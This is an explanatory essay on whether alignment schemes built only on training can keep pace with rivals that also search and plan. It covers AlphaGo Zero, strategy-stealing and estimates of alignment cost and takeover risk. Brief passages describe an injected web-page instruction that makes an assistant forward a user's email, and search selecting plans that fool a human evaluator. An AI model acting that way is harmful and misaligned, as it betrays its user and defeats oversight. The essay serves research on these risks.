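# Can alignment methods based only on learning compete with adversaries that also search and plan?

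## Learning, search and planning in AI systems

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. Several proposed solutions rely only on training, in which people or earlier models judge a model's behaviour and the training process adjusts the model accordingly. But other developers may build systems that search and plan as well as learn, and it is unclear whether an aligned system made only by training can keep up with them.

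Whether alignment methods based only on learning can compete with adversaries that also search and plan depends a good deal on how we define learning, search and planning. The differences are easiest to see in board games, because the rules are exact and the best-known programs combine all three.

### Policies, value functions and search

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to a target. In supervised learning, people supply the targets. For example, a network can learn from recorded games to predict the move that a human expert played. In reinforcement learning, the program plays without being given the right moves, receives a number as a reward (say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and learns by trial and error which moves bring more reward.

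A policy is a trained function from a situation to an action: given a chess position, it returns a move, or a probability for each legal move. A value function is a trained estimate of how well things will go from a given situation: given the same position, it returns, say, a 60% chance that White wins. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the value function with tic-tac-toe. Their program keeps a table with one number for every possible board: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss or a draw, and 0.5 for every board where the game is still open. After each move that it chose on the strength of the table, it shifts the earlier board's number a fraction α of the way towards the later one's:

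V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

With α = 0.1, the value of a board rises from 0.5 to 0.53 if that board led to one worth 0.8. Over many games, these updates carry the final results back to the values of the opening positions. Go has too many positions for a table, so a neural network has to estimate their values by generalising from the positions it was trained on.

Search means generating many candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best. The tic-tac-toe program does a simple form of this when it looks up every board it could move to and picks the one with the highest number. Planning is search over sequences of actions, using a model of their consequences. A chess player who works out the opponent's reply and then a counter-reply before moving is planning, and the model is the rules of chess plus some guess about the opponent. Sutton and Barto use "policy" to include procedures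 that run a search. The narrower sense, which covers only the trained function, is more useful here because the dispute over alignment depends on distinguishing that function from search.

Search helps because value estimates are imperfect. With a perfect model, searching deeper usually produces better choices, and searching to the end of the game makes the estimate unnecessary. But deeper search takes more computation. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are nearly 47 million ways to place the first three stones.

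Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning algorithm that copes with such numbers by exploring promising moves more deeply than the rest. It builds a tree whose root is the current position, and repeats four steps for as long as time allows:

1. Selection: starting at the root, it walks down the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far but leaving some room for neglected ones.
2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree it adds one or more new positions.
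3. Simulation: it estimates how good the new position is. The classic version does so with a rollout, which means playing the game out to the end with fast, crude moves.
4. Backup: it passes the result back up the path and updates the running average for each move in the tree along the way.

The program then plays the move with the highest average or, to guard against flukes, the one with the most visits.

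Traditional chess programs compute an explicit best line for both sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that this carries the largest evaluation errors up to the root, whereas averaging in MCTS tends to cancel them, but they did not test this explanation separately. Beyond chess, too, a procedure that keeps the best-scoring candidate favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake.

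### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017, combines these parts. It started from random play, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

The system is built around one neural network. Its input is the location of each side's stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus whose turn it is. The network outputs a policy **p**, which is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a value v, a single number that estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

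The program uses **p** to guide a search instead of simply playing the most likely move. Each search runs 1,600 iterations of MCTS and takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value found so far beyond that move, and U is a bonus that is large when the move has a high probability in **p** and shrinks as the move is visited more. When the search reaches a new position, it gets the position's value v from the network and passes v back up the tree. The share of visits to each move at the root gives a new list of probabilities, **π**, from which the program draws its move.

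Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which **p** gives 60%, 10% and 30%. The search starts with the first move, but the positions that follow it have low values, so more of the later visits go to the second. The final visit counts are 400, 1,120 and 80, so **π** is 25%, 70% and 5%. The search has moved the network's lowest-ranked move to the top, using only the rules of the game and the same network's estimates for later positions.

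The program plays both sides. When the game ends, the rules settle the winner, z, and each position from the game can then serve as a training example with two targets: training pulls **p** towards **π** and v towards z. For AlphaZero, the successor that runs the same loop on chess and shogi as well as Go, Silver and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

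The first term is the squared error of the win estimate. The second is smallest when **p** equals **π**. In the invented example, it is about 1.80 before training and can fall to about 0.75. The third keeps the weights θ from growing large.

AlphaGo Zero trained on examples drawn at random from the most recent 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and if it won more than 55% of them, it took over generating new games. A better network improved the search, which gave the next network better training targets, and this cycle continued through 4.9 million games. AlphaZero dropped the 400-game test and updated a single network continually.

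AlphaGo Zero therefore depends on both learning and search. Under this training rule, a policy without search would have only its own output to imitate. Learning is needed because planning at the moment of decision typically discards its results once it has picked a move, so the millionth search would otherwise begin with no better guidance than the first. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) independently introduced much the same scheme, called Expert Iteration, in which search plans case by case and a network generalises the improved moves to positions that the search never examined. The resulting program learned the board game Hex from scratch and beat MoHex 1.0, an established search program. Outside games, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) takes Expert Iteration as background for training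 language models on the results of searches.

The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, and its search used rollouts. AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, and Silver and Hassabis state that it uses no rollouts; its search uses the value estimate v instead. The two programs are easy to confuse, and the confusion appears in the alignment literature. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the researcher Paul Christiano offers AlphaGo Zero's loop as a model for iterated amplification, his own proposal, in which many calls to a model replace the tree search. He describes the search step as MCTS plus "using a rollout to see who wins", which fits the original AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero's loop includes complete games only as the self-play games that supply the outcome z.

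Christiano also writes that both functions learn by supervised learning. This is a fair description of the inner step, where the network fits targets, but the targets come from the program's own searches and games, not from human experts. DeepMind did train a network of the same design on nearly 30 million positions from human games. According to Sutton and Barto, it predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player after a day of training. The analogy with amplification still holds after these corrections, because AlphaGo Zero trains its policy to match the output of a search that the policy itself keeps improving.

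### What "aligned" means

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) uses a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, particularly about what "trying" means for a machine. We cannot infer a system's motives from its training objective alone. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that this is what humans want.

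Under this definition, an aligned system can be very weak. A Go program that tries to win for its user but loses every game is still aligned with the user, so being competitive with other systems is a separate requirement. Adding search to make a system stronger can compromise its alignment. In Go, the rules determine who has won, however hard the program searches. Christiano points out in the AlphaGo Zero post that in other settings it is unclear where to find a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about. He also accepts that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

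### Where the search takes place

A learning-only alignment scheme covers only what a system gains by training. Search can take place in three possible places, and how much of it the scheme covers depends on which one.

A system can search during training and keep only the results. Removing the tree search from the finished AlphaGo Zero leaves **p**, a function that approximates in a single pass what 1,600 iterations of search would have returned. A network can absorb a lot this way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without any search. Everything the search contributed is then in the trained weights, so an alignment method based only on learning can at least be applied to it.

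Search can also run when the system is in use. The original AlphaGo used MCTS during live play but not during training, while AlphaGo Zero used it in both. More computing time then allows more search without further training, though the answer takes longer. This kind of search can work without hand-written rules. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained to predict the next board, the legal moves and their values, with MCTS then run over the model's own predictions. Training produces the model but not the search procedure that uses it, so a learning-only alignment method does not control that procedure.

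The last possibility is a network that has learned to search internally, sometimes because its designers intended it to. Schultz and colleagues also trained their model on search trees written as text. Within a single call, the model expands positions, evaluates them and passes the values back, with no outside program controlling the search. People can at least read this search, because the model writes it out.

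Networks can also learn to look ahead without being designed to. Jenner and colleagues took about 22,500 puzzles that the policy network of the chess engine Leela solves and a weaker version does not. They replaced the network's internal activations, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing those on the square where the player's following move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average at one layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the unrelated square with the largest effect, the average cut was only 0.55. A simple probe could predict that later move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely, so the result shows that learned look-ahead exists but not how common it is. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess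 neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, and more than one line of play. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found that an agent with no built-in planner, trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, formed internal plans that influenced its moves, by a process much like a search from both ends at once.

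However, internal look-ahead is not yet a dependable form of search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appears in Leela's intermediate layers but the final output replaces it, mostly with a quieter move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Steering the network away from its learned bias towards safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An external tree search is programmed to play the move its visit counts favour, but Leela's network had to learn such a rule, and its training had not reliably produced one.

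## What counts as an adversary and as keeping up with one

In writing on alignment, "adversary" can mean a competing AI system, someone who tries to trick a trained model, or a process inside a system that works against the system's own users. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor meant competing AI systems when she objected in 2017 that a learning-only scheme keeps up only with adversaries who also rely on learning alone. A defence against one kind of adversary may do nothing about the others.

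### Rivals, attackers and harmful optimisation

A rival is an AI system that other people build without safety restrictions and that an aligned system must match. The two systems never need to interact. Suppose one company trains a delivery-planning system under careful oversight, and a competitor sells a faster one that nobody has checked. Customers may switch, and the first company will be tempted to relax its oversight. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's revised safety framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

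An attacker is a person or system that chooses inputs to make a trained model behave badly. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page forwards its user's email. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for methods that are "secure", meaning they work even when "nature itself is behaving adversarially". He accepts that no system performs well on every input, and asks only that a bad input never lead the system to actively try to hurt people, at least while people still have physical control of the hardware and the training process. He worries less about human attackers than about a future in which launching an attack takes only money, and attacks can earn the money for more attacks.

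Harmful optimisation is a process inside one's own system that selects outputs because they fool or manipulate the evaluator (the person, model or program that scores them). It requires no outsider and no bad intent. Suppose a program generates business plans and keeps the one that a human reviewer rates highest, and one plan in a thousand has a flaw that the reviewer mistakes for a great strength. The chance that at least one plan has such a flaw is about 1% with ten candidates but nearly 100% with 10,000, and the program will then pick one of the flawed plans.

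Eric Langlois raised this concern about Christiano's own approach in the comments on *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a post in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. Langlois thought it would be easy and tempting for amplification to turn into a search that consists of repeatedly asking what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is. The search fails if the human misjudges some of the outcomes.

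A system can be safe from one of these adversaries and vulnerable to another. Christiano notes that an easy way to avoid building unsafe AI is to build a spreadsheet instead, but a spreadsheet could not compete with a rival's AI. A powerful planner on an isolated computer, with inputs that its owners have checked, is hard to attack and may outperform every rival, but its own search can still find a plan that fools the reviewer. A policy that answers in a single pass does not run that search during use, although its training may already have rewarded answers that fooled the evaluator. A well-chosen input can still mislead it, and a rival that plans may beat it.

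Search also makes each adversary more dangerous, because a rival can use it to find better actions and an attacker can use it to find inputs that break a model. If the developers of an aligned system add search to match a rival, they also make more candidates available to harmful optimisation. An answer to Taylor's objection therefore has to do more than show that an aligned system could run a search.

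### What "competitive" means

A system is competitive if it is nearly as capable as a named rival method and takes similar resources to train and run. To assess a claim that a system is competitive, we need to know the rival method, the tasks on which they are compared, and the resources each takes to train and run.

Christiano has used a wide and a narrow version of the comparison. *Desiderata for AI alignment* describes an ideal in which aligned systems match "the best AI that we could build by any means". The alignment method would need no extra engineering for each domain and little extra data or computation, and developers could use any technique. *Prize for probable problems* keeps a similar long-term goal but pursues it one technique at a time, by finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. For the time being, Christiano was looking for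 counterparts only to model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from reward without using a model of consequences to plan, and to planning in the style of AlphaZero.

He chose these because he thought they were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term, they were particularly hard to align, and work on them would probably produce widely useful methods. Naming a specific algorithm also helps because its training procedure is known. Researchers can trace where it would go wrong, change that step and compare the efficiency of the two versions, which they can't do with "the best AI anyone could build".

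Christiano also points out that it is easy to recognise a method as plausibly competitive but very hard to say how far an uncompetitive method falls short. An alignment scheme that forbids some technique is not competitive in general, but the loss could be trivial or ruinous. The same is true of a learning-only scheme whose developers avoid tree search because they cannot make it safe.

How much a system loses by not searching depends on the task. The chess network that plays at a rating above 2,600 without search is more than good enough against most human opponents, but it is at a disadvantage against the same network with tree search added. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Christiano imagined AI systems doing everything people now do for one another. On that view, alignment methods eventually have to be competitive across a very wide range of work, and planning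 will help in some of it as much as it does in chess.

How well an aligned system competes can also depend on whether its extra cost comes from training or from running it. Suppose a rival costs $1 million to train and $1 for each task it performs. Over 10 million tasks, the total is $11 million. An aligned system that costs twice as much to train but the same to run comes to $12 million, only 9% more. If it costs the same to train but twice as much to run, the total is $21 million, or 91% more. This makes distillation attractive. Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the results of a slower process, which moves the expense of careful oversight into training. One commenter on the prize post argued that the distilled agent could then be as cheap to run as an unaligned agent built with the same algorithm.

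Christiano's own threshold concerns how the extra cost grows. If c is the cost of the unaligned system and h(c) is the extra cost of aligning it, he wants h to be sublinear:

h(c) / c → 0 as c grows

If h(c) = √c, for example, a system that costs 100 units needs 10 more for alignment, or 10%, while a system that costs a million needs 1,000 more, or 0.1%. In the discussion of the prize, Christiano said that a constant overhead, such as one or ten times the cost of the unaligned AI, would make him pessimistic, and that evidence for it would qualify for the prize. If the overhead grew faster than the cost of the unaligned AI, he would consider the approach doomed.

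This threshold is demanding in the long run but barely constrains the overhead in any particular year. If h(c) = 1,000√c, the overhead is sublinear, but aligning a system that costs 100 units takes another 10,000. A developer would lose to its rivals long before the overhead became small relative to the system's cost. The definition of "competitive" therefore needs to include "at similar cost" as well as a favourable trend.

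Christiano cares about competitiveness mainly because a developer cannot safely adopt an uncompetitive alignment method alone. By default, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Regulation could prevent this within one country, though he thinks even that would be a huge headache. It is harder between countries, because a cautious country risks being overtaken by a less prudent one. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, but coordination becomes harder as that loss grows.

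A commenter on the prize post had the opposite worry, that iterated amplification might look safe enough to be extremely tempting to deploy while its subtler problems remained unsolved. The world could then be worse off than if only obviously dangerous systems were available. This is a fair warning against treating competitiveness as a good in itself, because a competitive method with a hidden flaw would spread quickly.

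### The dispute over scope

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, questioned whether one can limit the comparison to a particular technique. The exchange, in the comments under the prize post, began with creative insight, in which someone thinks about a problem for hours or years until a solution suddenly appears. People cannot observe the mental habits that guide this kind of thinking, so it is unclear how they could break it down into the small steps that iterated amplification needs. But a reinforcement learner might develop such habits on its own.

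Wei Dai concluded that iterated amplification could not be both aligned and state-of-the-art in performance. At best, it could be aligned if it broke tasks down far enough, or achieve state-of-the-art performance if it did not. He also thought that anyone who aims to compete with one kind of AI should expect to compete with minor variations on their own design. He asked whether Christiano was otherwise "cheating" by letting aligned AIs use techniques that their competitors were not allowed to.

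Christiano replied that he was trying to compete with a particular set of techniques, so that developers could use a safe alternative whenever they would have used one of them. If they had some other way to make an AI more powerful, such as a design found in a message from aliens, they would have to deal with its dangers separately.

Wei Dai then argued more generally that a reinforcement learner will presumably learn to reason with symbols and carry out arbitrary computations, either inside its network or on an attached computer. It could then run any other AI technique, or turn itself into a different kind of AI. Under one natural definition, competing with reinforcement learning therefore means competing with every kind of AI. Wei Dai assumed that Christiano had some other definition in mind, but could not find a clear line between an agent's learned thinking and an AI technique it is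 imitating.

Christiano wrote that we need "an aligned version of the optimization done by the RL algorithm", but not of every kind of optimisation that the trained agent might later decide to use. He suggested treating a problem as out of scope if it would also arise with a "secure human", a very smart human, or a large group of them in place of the AI. His definition of alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, so an aligned AI may still have to do dangerous things, including building another AI, and may fail at them. He expected a series of alignment problems, one for each technique, and hoped to solve just one of them, though he warned that "you could still easily die because your AI failed to solve the next".

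### An agent that writes its own planner

A firm might use reinforcement learning to train an agent that manages a warehouse and can run code on an attached computer. The agent could then write a planner, a program that generates thousands of schedules, simulates each one and returns the one with the lowest predicted cost, and carry out that schedule. Suppose a rival firm has used an aligned counterpart of the same training algorithm.

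If Wei Dai's broad definition is right, the second firm must match the agent together with its planner and any other program the agent might write, so no list of safe counterparts would ever be complete. Under Christiano's definition, the aligned algorithm has to use similar resources to produce an agent that is about as good at managing warehouses and at programming. Such an agent could write a planner too. The planner's objective might leave out something its users care about, such as the safety of the night shift, but a careful human programmer could make the same mistake, so this problem is out of scope under Christiano's definition.

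Christiano's answer works well if the aligned agent can write a safe planner with few more resources than an unsafe one takes. If it cannot, it must either run a planner it does not trust or work without one and fall behind. In the second case, the training method has met Christiano's definition, but the aligned firm still loses. Researchers can tell whether a method meets his definition. Wei Dai's definition is closer to what decides the outcome between real competitors, but nobody could show in advance that a method satisfies it.

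The case also shows that the line is hard to draw. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan internally through training, so Christiano's counterpart would have to match that planning and keep it aligned. If an agent instead writes out the same computation as a program after training, the program looks like an external aid, which Christiano excludes. If the agent wrote planners throughout training and was rewarded for the results, however, training would have shaped how it writes them and which cost formulas it chooses. It seems reasonable to count at least this skill as a product of the training algorithm, and therefore as within scope. That would settle many practical cases, but Wei Dai's complaint would still apply to an agent that first thinks of writing a planner after training.

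### Estimates of the cost of alignment

In 2019, in the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter named Ofer framed the gap in terms of development time. If OpenAI had $10 million a year, the rest of the world stayed the same, and it needed X years to build an AI with general, human-like abilities as fast as it could, how long would it need to build an aligned one by iterated amplification? Ofer used a narrow version of the method, in which distillation consists only of supervised learning and whatever is needed to make that learning safe.

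| Time needed for the aligned system | Example: if X is five years | Ofer's credence that it takes at most this long |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 years | 0.1% |
| 1.1X | 5.5 years | 3% |
| 1.2X | 6 years | 3% |
| 1.5X | 7.5 years | 4% |
| 2X | 10 years | 5% |
| 5X | 25 years | 10% |
| 10X | 50 years | 30% |
| 100X | 500 years | 60% |

The remaining 40% is for more than a hundred times as long, which in practice means never. Ofer's reason was his general expectation that developers who can search freely over all kinds of networks will probably do much better than developers restricted to methods that people can trust. He said he knew of no strong evidence either way, so the table should carry about as much weight as one person's intuition. He still thought that amplification might be the most promising approach available, and that it would probably need help from governance. He suggested that it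 might be necessary to stop anyone with $10 million from buying millions of hours of computing time.

Similarly, Wei Dai thought that someone who optimises for efficiency alone will probably achieve more of it than someone who also optimises for safety. But he was unsure whether to defer to more optimistic researchers such as Christiano, who had thought about the details. He also doubted that research would settle the matter in time for governments to prepare. A safety approach may make little progress because the goal is out of reach, but also because the approach is wrong, the people working on it aren't good enough, or they started too early.

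Christiano said in the same discussion that he normally put the probability that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Wei Dai welcomed the number and asked whether it covered all risks to humanity's survival or only those from AI, whether it applied until advanced AI arrived or forever, and whether "fine" meant survival or a nearly ideal future. Without answers, we can tell from the figure that Christiano was much more hopeful than Ofer, but not by how much.

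This 50% is also easy to confuse with another that Christiano gave. In a 2017 post that Ofer quoted, he put the chance that one technique, amplification, could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". *Why AI risk might be solved* reports a third figure, Christiano's estimate that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. He reached it by counting several ways in which disaster might not happen, including coordination.

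More recent work measures the cost of alignment directly, but in a different sense. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a difference between two test scores:

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre is a model's weights before safety training, θ_safe is its weights afterwards, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models, defining the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, or zero if there is no drop.

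The alignment tax can be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to the usual training material only marginally affects general abilities. The method requires no new algorithm or architecture, and developers are more likely to adopt methods that are simple to implement and reduce capability little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that studies of the tax measure different aspects of it, and finds no reason to assume that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

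These results suggest that not every safety measure greatly reduces performance. But they are little help in answering Ofer's question, because they compare a model with its own earlier version. Suppose a model scores 80 before safety training and 79 after, a tax of 1. If a rival adds search to the original model and scores 90, the safety-trained model is 11 points behind. A small tax also does not show that the model would stay aligned if its owners added the same search.

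In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover in five situations that differ in how much time and effort goes into safety. He puts the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work (Plan A), and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort (Plan E). According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, he puts it at about 45% for something like today's world, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. These too are one person's tentative judgments, and they measure the risk of takeover, not what developers must give up to align a system.

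In Plan C, which lies in between, a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and is willing to use that lead to work on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which sets out a strategy for this case, calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". If the alignment tax stays high, competitors who are racing hard will not adopt the leader's solution even if the leader gives it to them, and they may overtake the leader while the tax slows it down.

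We can compare this lead with Ofer's table. If X were five years, a twelve-month delay would correspond to 1.2X, to which Ofer gave only 3%. The ten years of Plan A would correspond to 3X, which falls somewhere between 5% and 10% in his table. The comparison is rough because Ofer assumed a budget that is now tiny for a leading laboratory, and because he counted the time for a whole project. The roadmap's figures are for a pause near the end, when AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves and might shorten the work a great deal. Even so, a method whose delay Ofer would have thought remarkably short could use up the whole lead.

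Safety work is already delaying some AI development. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models to strengthen its safety protections, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (2026). The company's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Comparing test scores before and after safety training would not measure that delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in November for AI labs to agree on limits to AI capabilities, with safeguards required before each increase. If every leading lab kept to such an agreement, an aligned system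 would only have to match rivals that faced similar delays.

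## The argument that learning-only alignment matches only learning-only rivals

Jessica Taylor made her objection in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), where she treats Christiano's research as a strategy and looks for its assumptions. The objection concerns ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", which is Christiano's 2016 version of iterated amplification. In ALBA, a person who can consult many copies of the current model oversees the training of the next one. Taylor heads the passage "ALBA competes with adversaries who use only learning". We can set out her argument like this:

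1. Good actors can stay influential by copying their rivals' ways of gaining power while keeping their own aims.
2. ALBA can copy only what a rival gains through learning from feedback.
3. Some rivals will gain much of their power in other ways.
4. Therefore ALBA does not match those rivals, and good actors who rely on it will lose influence to them.

Taylor does not fully accept premise 1. It comes from a list of nine assumptions that she calls a caricature of Christiano's views, but one that brings out the philosophy behind them. She therefore judges ALBA by Christiano's own strategy.

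### Copying a rival's way of gaining power

In Taylor's reconstruction, an agent first gains as much influence as it can and later uses that influence to fulfil its values. She calls the plan for gaining influence the "expansion strategy" and the plan for using it the "payload". Suppose two people run identical trading programs, one to pay for malaria clinics and the other to build a palace. The trading is the expansion strategy, and the clinics and the palace are the payloads. If every strategy divides in this way, a good actor can work out the most effective expansion strategy open to a bad actor and use it with a better payload. Good actors who start with most of the power will then end with most of it. This fits Christiano's search for an aligned counterpart to each powerful technique.

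Taylor proved a mathematical version of the idea in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Each of n players chooses an action, and player i receives a share sᵢ of some total, with

sᵢ ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how its opponents choose their actions. It can then secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are.

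In the proof, the majority copies the opponents' strategy. If ten of 100 players are opponents, k is 10, and the other 90 players form nine groups of ten. Each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the opponents use, so the groups don't need to coordinate with each other. Nothing in the game distinguishes the ten groups, so each group's expected share is a tenth of the total, and the majority's is nine tenths. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half, so the guarantee can't be improved in general.

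Taylor saw a major problem in applying this to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. A shipping company cannot gain a rival's harbour by repeating what the rival did. It would need to copy how the rival turns circumstances into a plan, and Taylor thought it was not obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour. The problem is worst when the rival plans. A chess player who repeats a strong program's moves in a different position will soon lose, because the moves were right only for the program's position.

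In 2019 Christiano stated premise 1 more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures about as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Under this assumption, if unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled 99%, people could expect to keep about 99%. Christiano considered this a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail.

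In the comments, Christiano explained that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find a strategy, rather than observe the strategy and copy it. This deals with Taylor's problem about circumstances, but it makes premise 1 more demanding. If the rival found its strategy by planning, the aligned system needs a planner about as strong, which it can direct at its own users' aims. Christiano therefore named failure to align AI as the most important way strategy-stealing could fail. If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who want paperclips. So we can't use strategy-stealing as evidence that aligned systems will keep up with planners, because it assumes that someone has already aligned a planner.

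Wei Dai doubted that an aligned AI could use the rival's procedure. An unaligned AI can plan directly for its long-term goal, but Christiano's aligned AI has no such goal and defers to what its users want in the near term. A person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is taking better positions and still be unable to stop it, except by handing every decision to another program that optimises directly for winning. This criticism challenges premise 1, because the payload, deference to a human, weakens the expansion strategy.

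Christiano answered that the AI could look for resources useful for many different goals. If its user expected other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same kinds of resources. That seems right for money or computing power, whose usefulness people can recognise in advance. It is less convincing for a move that helps only at the end of a long plan, because the user would have to trust the planner without following its reasons. The two did not resolve the point.

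Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem with premise 1 in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). A training method may serve some aims better than others. To measure this, he compares a trained model M with a procedure that picks at random from the top fraction q of possible actions, ranked by how well they serve an aim U. Picking from the top tenth is roughly as good as drawing ten actions at random and keeping the best. If q* is the fraction at which this procedure does as well as M, the model's optimisation power for U is

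opt(M, U) = −log₂ q*

A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the optimisation power of the models it produces varies little across the aims people might give them. To take invented numbers, a method might produce a model that raises a company's profits as effectively as the best of 1,024 random actions (10 bits of optimisation power), but improves public welfare only as effectively as the best of eight (3 bits). Hubinger imagines an AI that faithfully tries to do what the chief executive of Google asks, but is much better at making money than at putting the world in a good state. The executive might give it more and more resources, by choice or because competition left him little alternative, and his other values would lose out. Hubinger thinks current training methods favour aims that are easy to measure. If he is right, good actors with hard-to-measure aims will be at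 a disadvantage even against rivals who use the same learning algorithm.

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* presents the most fundamental challenge to the split between expansion strategy and payload. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour that gets something done, the values that direct the labour, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. AI systems could take over all the labour while human values still directed it, but Carlsmith thinks some values are themselves a competitive disadvantage.

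Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. The locust-like agent will burn it, but people who want to use the galaxy for something will not, and neither will an AI that wants to make paperclips. They could copy the locust-like agent's strategy only by destroying the resources they want to use. An agreement would not help either. The people and the paperclip maker have a reason to make a deal, since both would be better off if neither wasted galaxies, but the locust-like agent is content to keep burning them. Carlsmith also mentions milder cases, such as an agent that refuses to lie and cheat while its competitor does both.

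How much the locust-like agent matters depends on the physics of space travel and war. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, and that letting such agents compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The example also concerns a very distant future, whereas an aligned system that refuses to lie could be at a disadvantage much sooner, whether or not either side can plan.

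Another objection to premise 1 is that some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that a hidden group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources could have a high chance of winning by a surprise attack, after which it would be too late for others to copy its strategy. Christiano's own list includes related cases, such as an AI that does not need ecosystems and can threaten to destroy them, a threat people cannot make in return.

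Taylor thought the split was broadly correct for fully automated, highly programmable systems but broadly incorrect for systems that involve people, because power can corrupt people. She also denied that most powerful interests today would choose a good payload, and concluded that good actors need some strategies that bad actors can't use.

Nearly all these criticisms make the outlook worse for good actors. If premise 1 is false because copying is not enough, good actors may lose even with an aligned version of every technique. The criticism about coordination is the exception, because actors who can agree to restrain dangerous rivals don't have to match them. Taylor listed the assumption that powerful actors can't coordinate, and objected that they can and that altruists ought to be better at it than others.

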